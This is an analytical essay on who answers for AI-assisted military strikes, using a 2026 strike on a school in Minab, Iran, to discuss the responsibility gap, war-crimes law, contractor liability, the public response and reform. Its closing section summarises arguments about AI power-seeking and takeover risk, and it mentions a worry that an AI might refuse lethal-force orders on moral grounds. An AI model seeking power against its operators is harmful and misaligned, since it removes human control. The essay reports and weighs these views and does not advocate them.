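Investigators can find the cause of an accident without finding anyone to blame for it. In the invented airliner case, the developers did not know that their software update would endanger the flight, the army installed it after good test results, and the crew had a minute to decide. Some philosophers would argue that nobody was responsible for the 148 deaths.

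### The responsibility-gap argument

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could answer for it. His reasoning has five steps:

1. An armed force may use a weapon only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
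2. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
3. The programmers cannot, because they could not foresee what an autonomous machine would choose to do.
4. The commander cannot, because ordering the mission did not control the machine's choice of target.
5. Nobody else is a better candidate, so armed forces should not use such weapons.

The claim about the machine is hard to dispute for systems of intermediate capability. Deleting a faulty classifier is a repair, not a punishment.

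Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the people who used it anyway accepted that risk. And the more freely a machine chooses, the less its makers can predict what it will do. But people are often responsible for harm they could not predict in detail. A builder who leaves out fire doors can foresee that tenants may die in a fire, without knowing which ones. Developers who train a classifier on very few examples of airliners can likewise foresee that it may misidentify one, even if they cannot say which.

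A similar objection applies to the commander, who decides whether to use an unpredictable weapon. Someone who releases a tiger in a market is responsible for the deaths, although the tiger picks the victims. Sparrow accepts that commanders are responsible for some unpredictable outcomes, such as shells going astray, but thinks holding them responsible becomes unfair as more depends on the machine's own choices. His reply is somewhat persuasive if the commander had good reason to believe the weapon was safe. A commander who relied on thorough tests took a reasonable risk, and it would be harsh to treat the resulting deaths as killings by the commander.

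The remaining cases are accidents in which everybody acted reasonably. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that a weapon should be judged by whether it distributes the risks of war fairly, not by whether somebody is to blame for each death. If a well-built bridge collapses in an unprecedented flood, nobody may be to blame, but few people would conclude that building bridges is wrong. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, so Sparrow's first premise, read strictly, would rule out far more than robots.

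The argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning in service and makes choices its users cannot anticipate. With today's systems, a more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little. According to a New York Times report relayed by Human Rights Watch, Central Command officers created the coordinates for the Minab strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Commanders then approved the target, and staff may have expected Maven to catch errors. Investigators could question all of these people and perhaps find nobody whose own part looks like a crime.

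### What an investigator would have to prove

| Legal route | Who answers | What an investigator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| War-crimes prosecution | An individual | The person took part in an unlawful attack and intended it or, in some courts, knowingly took the risk |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known but did too little to prevent or punish it |
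| State responsibility | A government | Its forces carried out the attack, and the attack broke a rule such as the duty to verify targets |
| Military discipline | A service member | The person had a duty and neglected it |
| Lawsuit | A company | A defect or carelessness caused the harm, and the company cannot attribute it to a military decision |

Proving the accused's mental state is usually the hardest part of a war-crimes case. An officer who forgets to check whether a building is still a barracks is negligent, while one who realises that it may well be a school and approves the strike anyway is reckless. The treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers take to exclude recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in 2003, when its judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians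 includes doing so recklessly, but not negligently.

Reliance on AI can make recklessness harder to prove. If staff honestly believed that Maven had checked the records, they may not have known they were taking a risk. Even if that belief was careless, it would be evidence of negligence rather than recklessness. Investigators would therefore need to know what information the staff had received about the software in training and manuals.

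### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In its report of 17 September 2026, the UN-backed mission on Iran said the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that it had found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the central passage, which concerns the old record. The mission held that failing to update the targeting databases and to verify the target before the attack "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, the United States struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also cited public statements by American leaders as signs that protecting civilians had become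 a lower priority. Hegseth, for example, had dismissed "stupid rules of engagement".

On this basis, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* describes this as a finding that the United States intended to strike a civilian target. The passages it quotes support a narrower finding, that planners meant to hit the building and were reckless about what it was.

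The failure to verify is well supported, but the public evidence that anybody was aware of the danger is thinner. The best of it is CNN's account of commanders overriding warnings about old intelligence. Even if no single warning pointed to a school, a commander who overrides many of them can expect some mistakes. Suppose 100 old sites each have an independent 2 percent chance of now being civilian. The chance that at least one is civilian is

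1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. The commander would know that the list probably contained a civilian building, while the risk for any one building was only 2 percent. Whether that counts as a "substantial risk" depends on whether a court looks at the building or the list. These numbers are invented, but a fast campaign with old records raises the same question.

The mission also found that the United States had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Other accounts of Minab describe an old database entry and do not mention this intelligence. If it existed, somebody had considered the site recently, which would strengthen the case for recklessness.

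Some lawyers who criticise American conduct still find the mission's reasoning weak. *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) criticises the mission's analysis while maintaining that the United States has undoubtedly committed war crimes in this war. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which in treaty law mainly describes attacks that are not aimed at a specific military target, or that use weapons that cannot be aimed precisely enough. The missiles at Minab hit the building that planners had chosen, apparently because they believed it was military. That looks more like a failure to take precautions, which breaks the law of war but is not in itself a listed war crime.

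The mission worked without American evidence because the US government did not answer its requests. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, tells the Human Rights Council that investigators also had no access to Iran. They interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, much of which concerns Iran's repression of protesters. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

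The American government rejected the report without addressing its argument about verification. A White House spokeswoman said that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the war, and the State Department dismissed the findings as not credible because they came from a council the United States had left. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside report, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. In June President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, which would not rule out recklessness even if true.

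The mission cannot prosecute anyone. It named a state in its finding, but a criminal court would need a particular defendant. O'Brien (2026) points out in *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* that the United States is not a member of the ICC and has imposed sanctions on the court's officials. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the mission accuses them of crimes against humanity.

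### Superiors, states and discipline

Command responsibility fits software errors poorly because it holds superiors responsible for crimes by their subordinates, and a program cannot commit a crime. At Minab, a prosecutor would first have to prove that someone under the superior's command was guilty of a crime. A superior who learned of such a crime could also be liable for failing to have it investigated or punished, so the handling of the inquiry matters legally as well as politically.

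A claim against the state avoids most of these problems, because a state is responsible for its armed forces and an investigator does not have to identify the guilty officer. The main question at Minab would be whether the United States did everything feasible to verify the target, which Human Rights Watch regards as a duty under customary law. The school's website and the satellite images are strong evidence that it did not. On the public evidence, this is the easiest case to make, but no court can hear it unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran's case over flight 655 relied on aviation treaties and on a treaty of friendship, and the United States has since left the treaty of friendship.

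Military discipline has a lower threshold than a war-crimes trial. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the Pentagon raised its early inquiry to a "15-6" investigation, a formal Army command investigation that can lead to sanctions. Under American military law, it can be an offence to neglect a duty one should have known about. Commanders can also issue reprimands or remove people from their posts. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody, because it judged the attack unintentional. It disciplined nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 2021.

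### Suing the companies

American law bars most negligence claims against the government for combat or for harm in foreign countries, so victims may try to sue the manufacturer instead. Relatives of passengers on flight 655 sued both the government and companies that helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, reasoning that Congress had not wanted anyone to owe a duty of care to people targeted by American forces in combat, even by mistake.

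Contractors have a second defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

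Machine learning complicates the first condition. The Pentagon might specify that a classifier must recognise 95 percent of missiles, but nobody specifies each value it learns. A company could argue that the military approved the performance and accepted the errors. A victim's lawyer could reply that nobody approved the particular fault, especially if it arrived in a later update. Either side would need the contract, the test results and the company's warnings.

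A third ruling has narrowed these protections. In 2016 a suicide bomber employed by Fluor, a company supporting American forces in Afghanistan, wounded a soldier named Winston Hencely, who sued the company for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* describes the question as whether the government's combat immunity also shields a contractor that broke its contract and violated military orders. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that it does not. Under *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), federal combat immunity blocks such a claim only if the conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision".

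Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability* concludes that the ruling in the Fluor case weakens contractors' key defences. But Fluor provided services and did not design weapons, so a software company that built what the Pentagon ordered may still have the *Boyle* defence. A company that ignored its instructions is now more exposed to liability. Even if the Minab families overcame a claim of immunity, they would still have to prove that a defect in the software contributed to the strike.

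### Blaming the operator, or the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

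A civilian case shows why responsibility can be difficult to judge. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But they also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and its poor oversight of drivers, whose job was to watch a car that rarely required them to intervene.

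The Gettysburg shootdown is similarly mixed, because the ship's equipment was faulty but the captain's decision also mattered. The simulator test suggested for the airliner case would help identify a crumple zone. If most other crews make the same mistake in the simulator, punishing one operator will not prevent the next accident.

People can also avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that the computer could become a scapegoat, because blaming it ends the search for the people who built it badly or used it carelessly. An officer who approved an unchecked target might say that Maven gave no warning. An accident can lead to both kinds of evasion if an analyst loses their job and senior officers blame the rest on software. Investigators can guard against this by asking, for each failure, who had the authority and the information to prevent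 it.

### Compensation without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed holding states liable even when no individual is to blame. In *War Torts* (2016) she argued that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or shoot down an airliner without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would have committed a war crime. She therefore wanted states to be liable for serious violations caused by these weapons. In a 2022 article she went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. Criminal trials could still be held where there was evidence of a crime.

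If a state had to pay for harm without proof of fault, an investigator would have to prove only who carried out the attack and what harm it did. At Minab, the families would not need to know what Maven displayed or what any officer believed. A 1972 treaty set a precedent outside war by requiring a state that launches a space object to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, without proof of fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978.

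The main objection is that compensation could become a price for killing civilians. The 1996 settlement over flight 655 gives a rough idea of that price. It set $300,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not. If all 34 adults in the Airwars minimum count for Minab had earned wages, the same rates would give

(123 × $150,000) + (34 × $300,000) = $28.65 million

before inflation. That is about 0.003 percent of a $1 trillion defence budget, too little to make a rich country more careful, and it values a child at half as much as a working adult. Higher payments would deter more, but governments would then have even less reason to sign the treaty. They would also have more reason to deny an attack altogether. The UN mission attributed a second strike on 28 February, which hit a sports centre in the Iranian city of Lamerd, to American forces, and Central Command denies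 having carried it out.

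## How do governments and the public respond, and does reform follow?

American officials first defended the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, then admitted after 19 days that it was a mistake. By contrast, nearly nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the United States had still not acknowledged it, according to legal scholars cited in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

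### Kabul and Minab

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in the courtyard of a house. Surveillance teams had followed the car for about eight hours and believed it was carrying explosives for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had been loading containers of water. The missile killed ten people, seven of them children. People chose the target, and AI has no role in any public account of the mistake.

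| Time since the strike | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 week | General Mark Milley, the top American officer, calls the strike "righteous" | Hegseth says the military is investigating, and President Trump blames Iran |
| Within 2 weeks | The New York Times identifies the driver as an aid worker | Members of Congress ask whether AI helped to choose the target |
| Within 3 weeks | The head of Centcom admits a "tragic mistake" | No admission |
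| Within 5 months | An Air Force general publishes his main findings, and the defence secretary orders new protections for civilians | An Air Force general submits his report to Centcom, and senators demand its release |
| Later | The Pentagon adopts a full reform plan after a year | The report is still unpublished after nine months |

Journalists forced the admission in the Kabul case. They reached the house, interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues, and obtained security-camera footage of him filling containers at his office. Without secret records, they showed that the official account was probably wrong.

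Much of the information about the Minab school strike came from anonymous officials. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) dates the first such report to 5 March, when Reuters revealed that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) then cited two officials who described the preliminary finding of American responsibility. One blamed a "targeting error", and a current government official called the strike "colossal negligence". Trump had blamed Iran by then, and on 24 June he still said, "I don't think it was us."

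Letters from Congress achieved less. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon in March. The House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) says that more than 150 House members signed and that none of the letters received a substantive answer. *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that in July, 25 senators gave the Pentagon a week to finish the investigation and hand over its full findings, with an unclassified version for the public. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing.

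The September 2026 hearing on military AI also had limited force. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) announced it as an examination of AI's human rights and humanitarian implications. The warnings about human approval that Oliverio reports from the hearing are now on the public record, but the commission, a House body, has no authority to act on legislation.

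In both cases, the delay was mostly in telling the public, because some people inside the military understood the problem very early. Documents that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit in 2023 showed that analysts concluded within hours that the Kabul strike had killed children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school.

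Several things could explain why the second delay was so much longer. The American war in Afghanistan ended the day after the Kabul strike, whereas the war with Iran had just begun. Foreign reporters could visit Ahmadi's house but not Minab. Trump had also committed himself to a different account, so an official who accepted responsibility would have had to contradict him. With only two cases, it is hard to say which mattered most.

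The Kabul admission led to no discipline, but it helped bring about Austin's civilian-protection plan. Hegseth cut most of that programme less than three years after Austin adopted it, which suggests that a new administration can undo reforms even when they follow a quick admission.

### What Palantir and the Pentagon changed

Palantir responded to Minab by denying responsibility and building tools to re-examine intelligence. Louis Mosley, its head for Britain and Europe, told the BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026). The tools also look for facts that would disqualify a target, a source told Bloomberg. By November, Palantir had made civilian protection part of how it presents itself in Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

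The tools could prevent another accident like Minab if they can read the system in which the analyst recorded the school in 2019. But Bloomberg's sources criticised the reliance on software, and the tools could increase it. Staff who wrongly expected Maven to catch old intelligence will now have a better reason to expect it, and may stop looking for the errors it still misses. Nobody has published a test of the new tools.

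In March, before the investigating general had submitted his report, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Brian Hudson describes this decision in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) and objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave harm to civilians. Centcom did hold a symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times.

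### What the incoming Congress plans to investigate

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will be able to subpoena records and witnesses when they take control on 3 January 2027. But NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026), which draws on conversations with committee staff, reports that their plans for the Iran war concern its cost and the president's failure to seek authorisation from Congress. The list does not mention Minab or AI targeting.

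Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, has promised "vigorous oversight" and made the war with Iran his top priority. Morgan (2026), in *‘Vigorous Oversight’ Coming To Pentagon, Top House Armed Services Democrat Says*, reports that Smith also wants to examine contracts with private companies. Those could include Palantir's, although Smith does not name the company in his quoted remarks. Morgan (2026), in *This Is Not The End Of It*, reports that Jim Himes, on the intelligence committee, plans to look at staff cuts and covert operations. Staff cuts may be relevant to Minab if they affected the people who maintain targeting records.

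Hegseth is a more prominent target than Maven. Thomas Massie, a Republican who opposed the war, introduced articles of impeachment that accuse Hegseth of, among other things, failing to do enough to avoid civilian casualties. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee, where they will probably expire with the current Congress. A later impeachment could bring out evidence about Minab, but it would also give each party a reason to judge that evidence by whether it helped or hurt Hegseth.

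Individual members have shown more interest in AI. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate AI's role at Minab, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he would normally become its chairman in January. An inquiry into Maven is therefore quite possible, but as of late November no committee appears to have announced one.

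### Whom the public blames

Opinion polls show broad opposition to autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 55 percent opposed them and 26 percent supported them. About seven years later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned an Ipsos poll in 28 countries, which found 62 percent opposed and 21 percent in favour. Both surveys asked about the weapons without saying what the alternative would be.

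In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz tested how firm this opposition is. In two survey experiments, Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. A government that defended its weapons on these grounds after an accident might keep more support than the polls suggest.

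Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka studied errors more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large sample of Americans that compared three worries about autonomous weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that nobody can be held responsible for the harm, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on whether participants believed the weapon made more errors than a human-controlled one. The evidence on dignity was limited, and the worry about responsibility mattered less. A well-publicised accident could therefore reduce support, but a convincing claim that machines make fewer mistakes could restore it, even if nobody had settled who should be held responsible for those mistakes.

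Participants in these studies usually still blame people. In a 2015 experiment, James Igoe Walsh found that Americans still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused a bad outcome, and also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019) presented a dilemma in which a human pilot, an AI program or an autonomous drone had to decide whether to attack terrorists at the risk of killing a child. They found that 72 percent of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, but only 51 percent were comfortable judging the drone. Those who judged the machines blamed them differently from the pilot, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command.

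It is less clear whom people blame when a person and a machine share a decision, as they do with Maven. The nearest evidence is a 2020 study of partly automated cars by Edmond Awad and colleagues, in which participants blamed the car less than the human driver when both made a mistake. If people judge targeting software the same way, they will blame an officer who approves its bad suggestion more than they blame the software. This would help to produce the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

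All these studies predate Minab, and their participants read short accounts in which the facts were not in dispute. The midterm results don't show how the public responded to Minab either. The war had raised fuel prices, and Morgan reports that Democrats built much of their campaign around the cost of living, so a vote against the war was not necessarily a vote about the school or about AI.

### Suspend, restrict, patch or carry on

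Long before voters or committees react, commanders have to decide whether to suspend a system, restrict its use, change its software or carry on as before.

Suspending a system after an accident gives investigators time and prevents a repeat, but the military loses whatever the system was doing. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023 and killed eight people, the American military grounded all its Ospreys for about three months and had to use other aircraft. Software built into many tasks may be harder to remove. When Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, because of a dispute over limits on their use, Palantir had to replace Anthropic's language model, Claude, in Maven. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* quotes a source who said that parts of Maven would have to be rebuilt. If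 Claude had instead been removed because it caused an accident, the Pentagon would have had the same problem during a war.

An invented example shows how the cost of suspension depends on the threat. Suppose the army in the airliner scenario can switch off the new classifier in its other batteries and leave crews to judge radar tracks themselves. With the classifier, 5 percent of enemy missiles get through. Without it, 15 percent do, and each of them kills six people on average. If the army expects 40 missiles in the next two weeks, switching off the classifier would cost on average

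40 × (0.15 − 0.05) × 6 = 24 lives

A second airliner would carry about 148 people. The suspension therefore saves lives only if it lowers the chance of another such accident by more than

24 ÷ 148 ≈ 16 percentage points

If the army expects only two missiles, the loss falls to 1.2 lives and the threshold to 0.8 points. The calculation counts all deaths equally, although a commander might reasonably give more weight to passengers, who never agreed to take part in a war.

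Restricting the system can avoid this choice. Closing the airport would protect airliners without weakening the defence against missiles. After 2003, the Army required Patriot crews to use manual mode against aircraft. After American bombers hit a Baghdad shelter in 1991 and killed more than 400 civilians, commanders sharply limited attacks on the centre of the city.

At Minab, suspending Maven would have left the false record in the database and given staff less help in checking other targets. A better restriction would have been to stop attacking fixed sites with old records until somebody had looked at recent images. The delay would have caused relatively little military disadvantage because a barracks cannot move, although Iranian forces would have kept using some buildings for longer. Press reports do not show that Centcom did this. The Straits Times mentions a series of further incidents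 in which civilians were killed or injured, but its report does not establish that they had the same cause.

Patching is attractive when engineers know what caused a failure, but if they don't, a patch can hide the fault or create another one. In the airliner scenario, the classifier that led to the deaths was itself a patch, made because the system had missed cruise missiles.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of continuing to use a system while engineers prepare a fix. In October 2018 an automated control system on one of these airliners reacted to a faulty sensor, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. American regulators warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. They estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. A second crash killed 157 people within five months. Regulators then grounded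 the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. The case shows that a regulator can know a fault is likely to kill again and still judge that there is time to fix it. It does not prove that armed forces should always suspend a faulty system, because an airline can use other aircraft in the meantime, while a battery under attack usually has no substitute.

### Does an accident work as a warning shot?

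Some writers on AI safety hope that a limited accident will persuade governments to act before a much worse one. For this to happen, people must be able to see the failure, attribute it to AI and take it as a sign of a wider problem, and institutions must then be able to act. Even if each step had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, all four would happen only

0.7^4 ≈ 0.24

or 24 percent of the time.

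The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is moderately hopeful that people would contain serious AI failures, partly because they usually notice and correct failures. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he estimates that if AI systems sought power against human wishes and caused more than $1 trillion in damage, there would be a 40 percent chance of the failures going on to disempower humanity permanently. That leaves a 60 percent chance that people would contain them. He adds that competition could lead people to deploy dangerous systems anyway.

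Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022). He argues that if governments would not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19 killed millions, they are unlikely to coordinate on AI, which is a harder problem. But scientists and governments still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, so the weak response may show how much reform depends on establishing the cause, rather than that institutions cannot act. In May 2025 President Trump did order a pause in federal funding for some of this research, but this only partly answers Soares because it came more than five years after the outbreak.

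Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, has studied disasters as "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. His book *After Disaster* (1997) suggests that such events change policy more readily when organised groups already have proposals. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law within 17 months. Birkland has also warned that some official "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to show that somebody did something. Most of his cases are natural disasters and industrial accidents, which governments have less reason to keep secret than their own air strikes.

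The Minab strike met the condition of visibility because videos, satellite images and leaks made it known around the world within days. Other military failures might never become visible. AI's role at Barisha stayed hidden for more than six years, and the hospitals in the cyber scenario would not know that an armed force was involved.

The case for attributing the strike to AI was much weaker. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times, "The main problem was not the AI", though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. An American senator quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any role in targeting in the war, but that she needed to know for certain. In September, Warner, Reed and Coons cited public reports of an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated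 data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not show AI independently deciding to attack the school. This kind of dispute is likely after any accident with decision-support software, because a person always approves the attack.

Lawmakers also disagreed about what the wider problem was. The House members who wrote in March connected the strikes in Iran with cuts to civilian protection. The three senators linked Minab to careless adoption of AI. They also cited a second report, in which false information, possibly generated by AI, entered intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific and led to an aborted interception operation. The senators' published material does not establish that this happened. If it did, it was a clearer failure of AI than Minab, because the software itself would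 have made the error. But an aborted operation is less likely to hold the public's attention than the deaths of children at a school.

AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that at a House discussion in April, Yassamin Ansari raised concerns about the use of AI in the war, while John McGuire worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Policies that satisfy one of them might alarm the other.

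The Minab strike provides little evidence about the danger that concerns Carlsmith and Soares, that a more capable system might act against its operators, because Maven did not resist anyone. It is better evidence about Soares's narrower question of how governments behave after a serious failure. Events so far fit his pessimism fairly well, but nine months is too short for a final judgment, and the oil-spill law took longer than that.

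Institutions have so far used little of their power to act. States that wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons failed to get a mandate for one in Geneva on 21 November, after Russia objected. A treaty limited to such weapons would probably not have applied to Maven.

A more relevant proposal is in the House committee's annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft is also meant to force the report's release. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) expected no vote before December. Smith was not sure that Trump would sign the result. The House version's 30-day limit is also weak, because it starts only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon maintains that the investigation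 is still going on. After 3 January, a committee could subpoena the general's April report without waiting for the Pentagon to call it final.
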